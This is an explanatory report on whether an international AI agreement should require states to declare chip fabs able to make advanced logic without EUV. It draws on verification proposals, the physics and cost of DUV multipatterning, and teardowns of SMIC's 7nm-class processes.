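# Should an AI agreement require chip fabs to be declared if they can make advanced logic by DUV multipatterning?

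## Why an AI agreement would require chip fabs to be declared

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would probably have to control computer chips. Developers train the leading AI models on thousands of specialized chips at once, and inspectors can count chips, unlike algorithms or know-how. Several proposals therefore ask states to report the AI chips on their territory and to let inspectors track new ones from the factory to the data center. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and it is declarable if the agreement requires a state to report its existence, equipment and output.

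Drafters then have to specify which fabs states must declare. The simplest rule would cover only fabs with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced chip-printing tools on sale. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made fairly advanced chips without EUV, by printing the same layer in several passes on older machines. Should an agreement require states to declare such fabs too?

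An AI agreement would require chip fabs to be declared because an undeclared fab can supply AI chips that nobody counts, and the number needed to do harm may be small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, wrote the full text of a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations but leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 uncounted H100s wired together, which is a small batch for a commercial fab, would reach it in about twelve days.

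Other agreements could tolerate more undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on uses that take thousands of AI chips for several months, and a few hundred undeclared chips would matter much less under rules for such uses. The paper also points out that a rational cheat will pick the route inspectors watch least well, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors check every data center but miss a fab, a rational cheat would use the fab.

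### How a fab makes an AI chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimeters across in modern fabs. The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on the wafer, and a saw then cuts them apart into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Logic dies, which calculate, and memory dies, which store data, are usually made in separate fabs with different processes.

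An AI accelerator is a chip, or several chips in one package, built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is the standard example. Its logic die sits next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies wired closely enough to the processor to keep it supplied with data. Joining the logic and memory into one unit is called packaging, and it often happens at a different site from the logic fab. So the dies that leave a logic fab are not yet accelerators, and a shortage of HBM or packaging can delay finished accelerators even when the fab is running well.

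Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so a plain count of chips is misleading. Scher and colleagues instead count in H100-equivalents, each equal to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They also express this in total processing performance, a unit used in US export rules. It multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input, so one H100-equivalent is 990 × 16 = 15,840. A chip a third as fast counts as a third of an H100-equivalent. This matters for older fabs because enough of their weaker chips can match the computing power of a smaller number of faster ones.

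Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing technology a process node and give it a name such as 7nm or 5nm. The numbers once referred to a measurable feature of the transistor, but they are now trade names, and one company's 7nm may not match another's. A lower number still generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation.

The lithography machine has more effect than any other machine on how fine a fab's patterns can be. It shines light through a patterned plate, and its optics project a shrunken image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The fab then washes away part of the coating, etches the material underneath, adds new material, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines in one exposure.

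Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometers. Dry DUV machines have air between the last lens and the wafer, while DUV immersion machines have a film of water, which lets the lens focus the same 193-nanometer light into a finer image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light. Air and glass both absorb light at that wavelength, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. A fab that has only DUV immersion machines can still place lines closer together than one exposure allows by forming a single layer in several steps, which is called multipatterning. SMIC reached 7nm-class chips this way.

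### What the MIRI draft asks of fabs

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues puts a Coalition Technical Body, in effect the agreement's inspectorate, in charge of monitoring chip production. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, oversees that body.

The opening paragraph aims to have inspectors track every new AI chip from production to installation in a declared cluster and ensure that no unmonitored supply chain emerges. The second aim also applies to fabs that have never made an AI chip, so the next clause covers facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware".

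Which fabs must be declared depends heavily on the meaning of "potentially". It could cover only a fab that has a working process for such chips but no current orders for them. A broader reading would add convertible lines, which now make older chips but could make declarable ones after changes to their equipment. Scher and colleagues don't choose between these readings. They leave the monitoring methods and the definitions of a production facility, an AI chip and relevant hardware to an annex, where the threshold for declarable fabs would also belong.

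Before this clause can apply, somebody has to determine that a fab is potentially producing AI chips, and the inspectorate can only do so for a fab it knows about. For existing chips, Article V requires each state to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, but Article VI has no matching register of fabs. Intelligence agencies might find fabs the inspectorate doesn't know about. If states had a duty to declare their fabs, however, leaving one off the list would itself be a violation, and other states could act on it before the fab had shipped any accelerators.

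Monitoring starts with fabrication and continues through sale, transfer and installation. It covers the production of HBM and logic dies, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors cannot track production, or have not yet begun to, the state must halt production of AI chips until the inspectorate accepts the arrangements. A fab can still make other products during the halt, but the state has a reason to argue that a borderline fab falls outside the definition. A fab that closes or changes its business leaves the regime only after inspectors have overseen the change.

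The rest of the article is mostly about trade, and here the classification of DUV fabs has a side effect that is easy to miss:

- AI chips move between member states with a presumption of approval, under tracking.
- Equipment for making AI chips moves between members only if the whole Executive Council agrees.
- For sales of either to non-members, the presumption is denial.
- Other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, move freely between members.

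Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about accelerators because an accelerator is useful for a few years, while a production line keeps making new ones. They worry about a state that joins, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. A DUV immersion machine can make AI chips or ordinary ones. If the annex treats only EUV fabs as potential producers of AI chips, a member could probably buy DUV immersion machines from other members as ordinary equipment, without a Council vote, and build the capacity the stricter rule is meant to prevent.

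The last paragraph lets the Council cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile them ahead of a withdrawal. This cap also needs a complete list of fabs, because output from a fab that isn't on the list would not count toward the cap.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to tell from its outward appearance. As a precedent for inspections, they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a missile. Chips have no feature that is as easy to check from a factory gate. On closer inspection, though, they think present-day AI chips can be recognized by their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Because the HBM is joined to the logic die only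 at packaging, an inspector inside a logic fab would have to go by the design of the die.

### Fab inspection in other proposals

The main argument for declaring fabs is that there are few of them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They know of no central register of the millions of AI chips already in use. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, developers may soon be able to split one training run across many of them, and a state could hide AI chips among other computers. But new leading-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabs. Scher and Thiergart would have the key production sites register with a central verifier, and they rate inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. Human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees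 and audits of inventory would be used to check whether a fab has the capacity it claims and whether it makes or ships anything without authorization.

Even proposals that put the controls inside the chip require finding the fabs first. In their survey, Baker and colleagues discuss AI chips that would block forbidden workloads. Such chips help only if every fab builds in the lock, so verifiers would first have to locate the fabs, probably through human sources and satellite images. Another method in the survey is to check the location and owner of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction. These samples can be drawn only from recorded chips, so they would miss a hidden fab's output.

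According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who found EUV machines in a fab could fairly easily tell what kinds of chips it could make. They could estimate an upper bound on its output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, and take sample chips partway through production to check for any features the agreement requires.

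These measures are sensible, but a fab without an EUV machine, a key tool for leading-edge chips, may still be able to make accelerators. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capability as the way to evade fab inspections. They list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade a different method, the analysis of customs data. A domestic fab with only DUV machines would offer a bit of both customs evasions.

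The other relevant proposals also focus on the leading edge. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an agreement under which states would tell an international body the locations and technical specifications of their "cutting-edge" AI chips and the machines that make them. What states had to declare would then depend on how "cutting-edge" was defined. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats fabrication as a choke point where verifiers could confirm that hardware matches its expected design. It suggests tracking specialized equipment, with EUV machines as its example, to identify all the relevant fabs. The paper makes this suggestion only in passing, since it leaves the structure of the supply chain to other authors. But if verifiers tracked only EUV machines, they would count only fabs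 with EUV as relevant.

### The case for EUV as a marker

An EUV-only threshold would be easier to verify than one that also covered DUV. ASML of the Netherlands makes all the EUV lithography machines that chipmakers use, so a verifier could start from its delivery records and ask each owner to account for each machine. There is no single set of delivery records for DUV immersion machines, since Nikon sells them too and fabs have been buying them for about two decades.

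EUV machines are also hard to lose track of. Each is roughly the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and depends on the maker's engineers for installation and service. Scher and Thiergart think tracking such critical parts of the supply chain would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years.

When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in late 2025, the Taiwanese company TSMC had around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips in accelerators. Most AI chips were made with versions of its 5nm process, which probably only two or three plants could run. That process and TSMC's later ones use EUV, so a rule requiring fabs that use EUV to be declared would have covered most of the world's supply of AI computing power at just a few sites.

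The test is also simple to apply, because inspectors would only need to check whether a fab has the machine. They would not need to see its process recipes, which chipmakers guard closely, or argue about whether a process counts as 7nm. The many fabs that make older chips for cars and household appliances would be exempt.

Most of these points concern how easy the rule is to check. Only TSMC's market share bears on whether the rule catches the right fabs, and it is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects what companies bought when they were free to order from the best fab in the world. A state that cannot get EUV machines, or that wants to stay off the list, may accept high costs. Scher and Thiergart warn that when companies prefer a method because it saves money, a state may still be able to use another. They assume opponents willing to spend billions of dollars to get around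 an agreement, and they add that tracking the supply chain works less well if other ways of producing chips become viable. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain as narrow but note that China has an emerging domestic one that already produces some notable AI chips.

An EUV-only threshold is safe if fabs without EUV can make only a negligible amount of AI computing power. Whether they can make more depends on physics, cost and yield. If they can, the agreement must include DUV-only fabs, and its drafters must also decide which processes to cover. DUV immersion machines print 7nm-class logic, but they also print much older and more ordinary chips. Each less advanced process the agreement covers adds more fabs to inspect and produces weaker accelerators.

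## What DUV machines can print, and at what cost

Chipmakers describe how tightly packed a layer is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. TSMC's 5nm process, which uses EUV, has wires at a pitch of 28 nanometers (nm). No DUV machine can print lines that close together in one exposure. But a fab can print lines four times as far apart and add the lines in between by depositing and etching thin films, which in principle reaches 28 nm without EUV. Cutting the lines into a working circuit is harder and takes further exposures, which cost money and ruin some of the chips.

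### The limit of a single exposure

Engineers estimate the finest pattern a machine can print with the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, or smallest feature size. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, it is the width of one line, which is half the pitch. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. k1 covers everything else, including the illumination, the light-sensitive coating and the design of the mask (the patterned plate that the light shines through).

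Fabs have spent decades lowering k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a repeating pattern. Fine lines on the mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines send those beams out at wider angles. The lens has to collect at least two of them to form an image of the lines. Below 0.25 it collects only one, so the wafer is evenly lit.

Water helps by raising the numerical aperture. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1.0, and according to Newport's *Deep UV Photolithography* it rarely gets past 0.95. With a film of water ASML went from 0.93 to 1.2 in one step, as the company announced in *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005). Later immersion machines reach 1.35. With 193 nm light, that gives

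0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

so the smallest possible pitch is about 72 nm.

Production fabs stay a little above this. In SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, put the limit at 38 nm per line, or a pitch of 76 nm. He called that figure theoretical, but it corresponds to a k1 of 0.27, so it includes some margin. Newport gives about 40 nm as typical.

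SMIC's chips fit the higher figure. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of N+3, SMIC's third-generation 7nm-class process, at a laboratory run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The researchers found several middle wiring layers with a pitch of 80 to 82 nm and note that leading chipmakers generally set such layers at the limit of one DUV exposure. A DUV fab needs multipatterning for anything much tighter than 80 nm.

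### Dividing the pitch

The most direct method, litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), exposes the layer twice. The fab splits the pattern between two masks, each with every other line. It exposes the wafer through the first mask and etches those lines into a hardmask, a tough film that holds the pattern. Then it coats the wafer again, exposes it through the second mask and etches the lines in between. WikiChip Fuse's *GlobalFoundries 14HP process, a marriage of two technologies* describes two patterns at a 128 nm pitch combining into wires at a 64 nm pitch. A third exposure would divide the original pitch by three.

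LELE depends heavily on overlay, which is how accurately the machine aligns one exposure to the pattern already on the wafer. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm too far left, every other gap is 3 nm too narrow and the rest are 3 nm too wide. A fab may be able to tolerate that error when the gaps are 32 nm wide, but it is almost a fifth of the width of a 16 nm gap.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the problem by making all the lines from one exposure:

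1. The fab prints lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm and etches them into a sacrificial layer. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on those sides, as narrow strips called spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.

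The fab can etch the spacer pattern directly into the layer below as lines. On tightly packed wiring layers, the spacers often mark the insulating gaps between the wires instead, as *Comparison between multi-colored LEn SADP/SAQP and selective-etching SADP/SAQP* explains.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the last three steps, using the first spacers as the template for a second, finer set. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes one laboratory run. The researchers printed lines at a 90 nm pitch on an immersion machine, then deposited silicon dioxide spacers almost one atomic layer at a time. They shaped the spacers with a fluorine plasma and removed the mandrels with an oxygen plasma. After cleaning the wafer, they added a second set of spacers, removed the template with a chlorine plasma and etched the resulting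 pattern into silicon. The final pitch was 22.5 nm, a quarter of the original, and each line was about 7 nm wide at the top.

Despite its name, self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) needs only one exposure to form the lines. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* lists one lithography step and two spacer depositions. SAQP therefore depends more on a fab's deposition and etching equipment than on its lithography machines, at least until the fab has to cut the lines.

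### Which machine can reach which pitch

The Rayleigh limit applies to the lines the machine prints, before the spacers divide them. To end at a pitch p, SADP starts from a printed pitch of 2p, so the printed half-pitch is p. SAQP starts from 4p, and the printed half-pitch is 2p. Rearranging the formula gives the k1 that each method needs:

- SADP: k1 = p × NA / λ
- SAQP: k1 = 2p × NA / λ

The finest wiring layer in SMIC's N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nm. On an immersion machine, SADP would need a k1 of 32.5 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.23 to print it, which is impossible. SAQP would need a k1 of 0.45, which is comfortable. SAQP would need 0.39 for the wires in TSMC's 5nm process, which have a 28 nm pitch. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* contains this last calculation and concludes that a fab could make the 28 nm wires without EUV at a higher cost, but one a state could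 afford.

Older DUV machines can also print finer features than one might expect. Dry 193 nm machines (dry ArF, after their argon fluoride lasers) and the best 248 nm machines (KrF, for krypton fluoride) both reach an aperture of 0.93. The table gives the k1 each combination would need, and any value below 0.25 is impossible.

| Final pitch | Process with this pitch | Immersion, SADP | Immersion, SAQP | Dry ArF, SADP | Dry ArF, SAQP | KrF, SAQP |
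|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 nm | TSMC 16nm and 12nm | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 40 nm | TSMC 7nm | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 32.5 nm | SMIC N+3 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 28 nm | TSMC 5nm | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

SemiAnalysis points out that a dry ArF machine can reach the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7nm process and that a KrF machine can reach the 64 nm pitch of its 16nm process. Even a mid-range KrF machine with a numerical aperture of 0.8 would need a k1 of only 0.41 to reach 64 nm. By the resolution formula alone, KrF could barely reach 40 nm and dry ArF 28 nm, but with too little margin to rely on.

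These figures overstate what the older machines can do, because spacers can only divide long parallel lines. The breaks in those lines, and the holes that connect one layer to the next, need ordinary exposures, each limited to a pitch of about 72 nm on immersion machines, 104 nm on dry ArF and 133 nm on KrF. An older machine can fit fewer breaks on each mask, so the same layer takes more masks and more alignments. TSMC, Intel and SMIC all used immersion machines for their 7nm-class DUV processes. A 7nm fab with only dry machines is physically possible, but it would make sense only for a state that could not get immersion machines at all.

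### From lines to a working circuit

Spacers leave long lines that join in loops around the ends of the mandrels, but a circuit needs many short, separate wires. The fab therefore needs at least one more mask to set where the wires end. Abercrombie, of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, describes SADP as a two-mask process for this reason, with one mask for the mandrels and a second to block or cut.

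One cut mask is often not enough, because breaks too close together to print in one exposure have to go on separate masks. James, of the teardown company TechInsights, reports that Intel's 10nm-generation processes used three cut masks for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, and four for the lowest wiring layer. That wiring layer took five exposures in total, including one for the lines themselves. A forum analysis on the industry site SemiWiki estimates four exposures for the same layer in SMIC's N+2, the generation before N+3, and four or five in N+3. This evidence is weaker because the counts are inferred from images of finished chips.

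Every cut must also be placed accurately enough to sever one wire completely without nicking its neighbors, so both edges of the cut have to fall inside the gaps on either side of that wire. If the wires and gaps are each half a pitch wide, an edge aimed at the middle of a gap can miss by 20 nm in either direction at a pitch of 80 nm, but by only 8 nm at a pitch of 32.5 nm.

Engineers call the total miss the edge placement error. It includes overlay error, variations in cut size, uneven line spacing and rough edges. ASML has cut the overlay error of its immersion machines from 3 nm in the 2010 model to 1.4 nm in the NXT:2000i, as Raaijmakers reports. That fits within 8 nm, but the other errors add to it, and in a layer with four cut masks, any of the four can miss. EUV's advantage is that the fab has fewer exposures to align. The machines themselves are not much better at alignment. SemiAnalysis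 gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for both ASML's main EUV machine of 2021 and its top immersion machine of 2022.

SAQP can also space the lines unevenly. If a spacer is slightly too thick or a mandrel slightly too wide, the gaps alternate between too large and too small. Engineers call this pitch walking, and Applied Materials warns that it can hurt a chip's speed, power use and signals. In the laboratory run that started from 90 nm, pitch walking averaged only 0.5 nm. Rough line edges were a bigger problem, still varying by about 2.2 nm after SAQP. But the researchers were making plain fins on test wafers, which is much easier than making wires with thousands of cuts in daily production.

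Fabs can partly solve the cutting problem by making neighboring lines from different materials and choosing an etch that removes one and leaves the other intact. A cut can then be larger and overlap the next line without harm, so more of the cuts fit on one mask. The SemiWiki forum analysis suggests that this could save N+3 an exposure on its finest layer. *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, by the blogger chentfred, considers the same approach for processes well beyond 5nm, with either a DUV or an EUV exposure to start the lines. DUV processes may therefore come to need fewer exposures than they do today, and a drafter should allow for that.

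Narrow wires also bring a problem that no lithography machine can solve. Copper wires need a lining, called a barrier, to keep the metal from leaking into the insulator, and engineers have struggled to make it thinner than a few nanometers. With 3 nm of barrier on each side, a 40 nm wire has 34 nm left for copper, while a 16 nm wire has only 10 nm. With less copper, a wire has higher resistance and is less reliable, as WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* explains. EUV fabs have this problem too, but STEEL Team and colleagues found that the 32.5 nm trenches in N+3 taper more toward the bottom than those in the layers above, and that barrier material collects at the foot. This probably leaves even less room for copper.

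SAQP restricts chip designers too. GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker, developed a 7nm process without EUV and kept the wire pitch at 40 nm so that SADP would be enough. A tighter pitch would have required SAQP, and every wire on the layer would have had to run in the same direction at a fixed width, according to a blog post from the design-software company Cadence. GlobalFoundries' customers, who design the chips it makes, wanted very wide wires for some products and narrow ones for others, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017*. The company used SAQP only for the fins, at a 30 nm pitch.

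So the difficulty rises sharply at a pitch of about 38 nm, the limit of SADP on an immersion machine. Another analysis on SemiWiki puts the limit at the same pitch. TSMC's 7nm wires are just above it, and the finest layer of N+3 is below it. The next two wiring layers in N+3, at 38 and 40 nm, can still use SADP. STEEL Team and colleagues expect a denser successor to need about 35 nm on one of these two layers, which would then require SAQP as well. This is consistent with the formula, since SADP at 35 nm would need a k1 of 0.24, which is too low to print.

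### How many exposures a wafer needs

Only some layers of a chip need multipatterning, so total exposures grow more slowly than the count for the most demanding layer would suggest. Each mask normally means one exposure of the wafer. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* reports that 28nm chips use 30 to 40 masks. For newer processes, TSMC has published only relative mask counts. Scotten Jones, who models chipmaking costs, converted these into estimates on SemiWiki after a 2019 conference. The table shows his estimates, with the 16nm figure calculated from TSMC's ratios. The last row is a separate estimate by Cadence.

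| TSMC process | EUV masks | Total masks |
|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 0 | about 54 |
| 10nm | 0 | about 70 |
| 7nm, first version | 0 | about 78 |
| 5nm | about 15 | about 70 |
| 5nm, if made without EUV | 0 | over 100 |

At the same conference, TSMC's presenter said that each EUV layer saves more than three immersion layers. TSMC's N6, a later version of its 7nm process, uses EUV on up to five layers, according to AnandTech. If each of the five replaces three immersion exposures, a 7nm-class wafer needs roughly 68 exposures instead of 78. Making the wafer without EUV therefore takes about ten more exposures, or 15 percent. At 5nm, the same ratio gives 70 exposures with EUV and 100 without it, an increase of more than 40 percent.

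The jump is similar at Intel. Intel 4, the company's first process to use EUV, has wires at 30 nm. Smith (2022), in *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail*, reports that, compared with the previous process, Intel 4 needs 20 percent fewer masks but would have needed about 30 percent more without EUV. A DUV version would therefore have needed about 60 percent more masks than the EUV version.

In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7nm chip. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC, which also uses EUV. Total exposures per wafer could rise much less than this, because EUV replaces immersion exposures in particular. The estimate is rough, and the paper argues for tighter export controls.

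Earlier forecasts were much more pessimistic. In 2014 van den Brink told reporters that some 7nm layers would need as many as 13 passes without EUV, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*. A news report copied to a web forum, *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*, says he predicted 34 immersion steps for a 7nm chip, compared with nine with EUV. Those totals are so far below 78 that they must leave out most of the chip's easier layers. ASML was also trying to sell EUV machines at the time. Mark Bohr of Intel thought 7nm was feasible without them, and TSMC soon proved it was, although Intel used EUV for the process it originally called 7nm.

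### Where the cost and the lost yield come from

Each extra exposure requires another mask and another round of coating, exposing, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) adds two rounds of film deposition and etching. The extra steps take up machines and clean-room space, and keep wafers in the fab longer.

Lithography machines are a smaller part of the cost than one might expect. An NXT:2000i can expose 275 wafers an hour, or about 200,000 a month if it runs nonstop. A fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month and adds 30 exposures to each needs 300,000 more exposures a month, so it has to buy two or three more machines. At the prices in Fedasiuk and Torres's paper, these would cost roughly $110 million to $230 million. SemiAnalysis calculates that doubling the lithography cost of a 14nm-class wafer would raise its total cost by only about 19 percent.

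Yield is probably the bigger problem. Korczynski (2018), in *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches*, compared ways of making lines finer than any in N+3. Korczynski first assumed that no dies were lost, in which case immersion and EUV flows could cost about the same per wafer, but still favored EUV because it loses fewer dies and takes less time.

A fab pays to process the whole wafer however many dies work, so if the yield halves, each working die costs twice as much. Every added step is another chance to drop a particle on the wafer, etch too deep or misplace a cut. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1 percent of the dies, the fab would lose about a quarter of them. The extra steps also take time, so engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has fixed a defect.

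The most direct evidence of the effect comes from TSMC, which has made the same products with more and with less multipatterning. TSMC said in its 2019 annual report that N6 could give better yield and shorter production cycles than the DUV-only N7 on the same products, because EUV reduced the number of mask layers. It makes the same claim for customers who move an existing design to N6 without shrinking the die. TSMC was promoting N6 and did not say how large the gain was.

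DUV-only yields are not necessarily bad. TSMC says N7 set company records for how fast defects fell and production grew, although its wires stayed at 40 nm, within the reach of SADP. Intel pushed DUV further in its 10nm generation and was delayed by years. Smith reports that Intel attributed this to attempting too much scaling and too many new manufacturing techniques at once, so the delay can't all be attributed to SAQP. Intel eventually got the process into volume production.

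A 5nm-class process without EUV would be even harder. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, Jones (2022) thought 5nm and even 3nm were theoretically possible, since SAQP can reach a pitch of 20 nm, but expected them to require many cut masks and restrictive design rules, with rapidly rising costs. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

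## What has been made without EUV

Nvidia's A100, the leading AI accelerator before the H100, was made without EUV. TSMC made it on N7, its first 7nm process, with 54 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die. TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips without EUV by 2018, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis from the US think tank CSIS. TSMC later added EUV in a version called N7+, but STEEL Team and colleagues report that Huawei was the only N7+ customer, so the A100 can't have been made on it. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, just under a third of an H100-equivalent.

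Intel's 10nm family of processes, which includes Intel 7, also used only DUV machines. Neighboring transistor gates were about 54 nm apart, closer than in SMIC's densest process today.

TSMC and Intel could buy any equipment on the market, along with spare parts and servicing by the makers' engineers. Their success is a weaker guide to what a fab can do under export controls, for which the main evidence comes from SMIC.

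### SMIC's first two 7nm processes

SMIC's first known 7nm-class product was a Bitcoin mining chip made on its N+1 process. TechInsights took the chip apart in 2022 and found features small enough to count as 7nm. The previous SMIC process it had seen was 14nm (Abt, *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*). CSIS thinks SMIC may have been selling 7nm chips as early as July 2021. Mining chips are an easy first product because they have little of the dense on-chip memory (SRAM) that other processors need.

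A teardown shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but Abt points out that it cannot identify the machines that made them. So an inspector who had only a finished chip could not tell whether it came from an EUV fab. The evidence that SMIC works without EUV comes from trade policy. ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China when the Dutch government, under US pressure, informally agreed in early 2020 to block them.

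SMIC bought most of its other equipment legally. In December 2020 the United States told its officials to presumptively deny licenses to export items to SMIC if the items were "uniquely required" for processes of 10nm and below. Almost no machine except EUV fits that description, because nearly all the equipment for 10nm chips can also make 14nm ones. Suppliers pointed this out in their license applications, and CSIS reports that the Commerce Department frequently approved the applications. A threshold that covered only equipment with no use besides making advanced chips would have the same gap.

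The second process, N+2, appeared in August 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. With a 5G modem on the same die, it was much harder to make than a Bitcoin-mining chip. SemiAnalysis judged N+2 a true 7nm process by density, comparable to TSMC's 2018 process. It was still a step back for Huawei, since TSMC had made the earlier Kirin 9000 on its 5nm process.

Huawei stayed on SMIC's 7nm process, N+2, for two years. When it launched a laptop in May 2025, the processor was rumored to use a new 5nm process, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that it was still made on N+2.

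### What the N+3 teardown measured

SMIC's N+3 process came to market in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process that December. The most detailed public measurements are from STEEL Team and colleagues (June 2026).

Their laboratory cut thin slices through the chip's logic and memory in two perpendicular directions and imaged them with an electron microscope. For comparison, it did the same to the Helio G99, a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a process that uses some EUV. It measured only a handful of slices, and some features are just a few nanometers wide, so small differences between the two chips mean little.

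The pitches of 32.5, 38 and 40 nm for the three lowest wiring layers in N+3 come from these images. The finest wires in TSMC's N6 have a pitch of about 40 nm, so N6 wiring doesn't need quadruple patterning.

The researchers calculated transistor density from the sizes of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted at 60 percent) and a storage circuit (40 percent). N+3 came out at 113.4 million transistors per mm² and N6 at 107.7 million. Both processes place transistor gates 57 nm apart, so SMIC's 5 percent lead comes entirely from a shorter standard cell, the basic block that designers repeat across a chip. The cell is 228 nm high in N+3 and 240 nm in N6.

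SMIC achieved this density partly through layout. It places the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 puts it to one side. It also uses only two fins per transistor and a narrow gap between neighboring cells, as N6 does in its densest cells. TSMC offers designers a second set of larger, faster cells for the parts of a chip that limit its speed, but the teardown found only one set in the Kirin 9030. The researchers estimate that SMIC's on-chip memory is slightly less dense than N6's, which matters for accelerators because they carry a lot of it.

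The chip is much weaker on efficiency. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's current low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. Apple's chips are made on far newer TSMC processes, so the gap reflects both several generations of manufacturing and differences in design.

Apple's M1 is a fairer comparison because TSMC made it on its 5nm process in 2020. Its main core is 57 percent faster than the one in Huawei's Kirin at about the same power. It does 35 percent more work per clock cycle and its clock is about 16 percent faster, so most of the gap comes from the design, although a denser process also makes a bigger core more practical. Two of the Kirin's three core types couldn't hold their rated top speed, which suggests that heat, power or stability limited them.

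An accelerator with these weaknesses would need more electricity and cooling for the same computation, but it would still work, and a state that wanted one badly enough could pay for the extra power.

### Is N+3 a 5nm process?

TechInsights has described N+3 in several ways. In June 2025, before it had seen a chip, it called N+3 SMIC's 5nm process. On December 11, after measuring the Kirin 9030, it called N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, and "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5nm-class. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, a later reconstruction of the manufacturing steps, repeats the December 11 finding on density.

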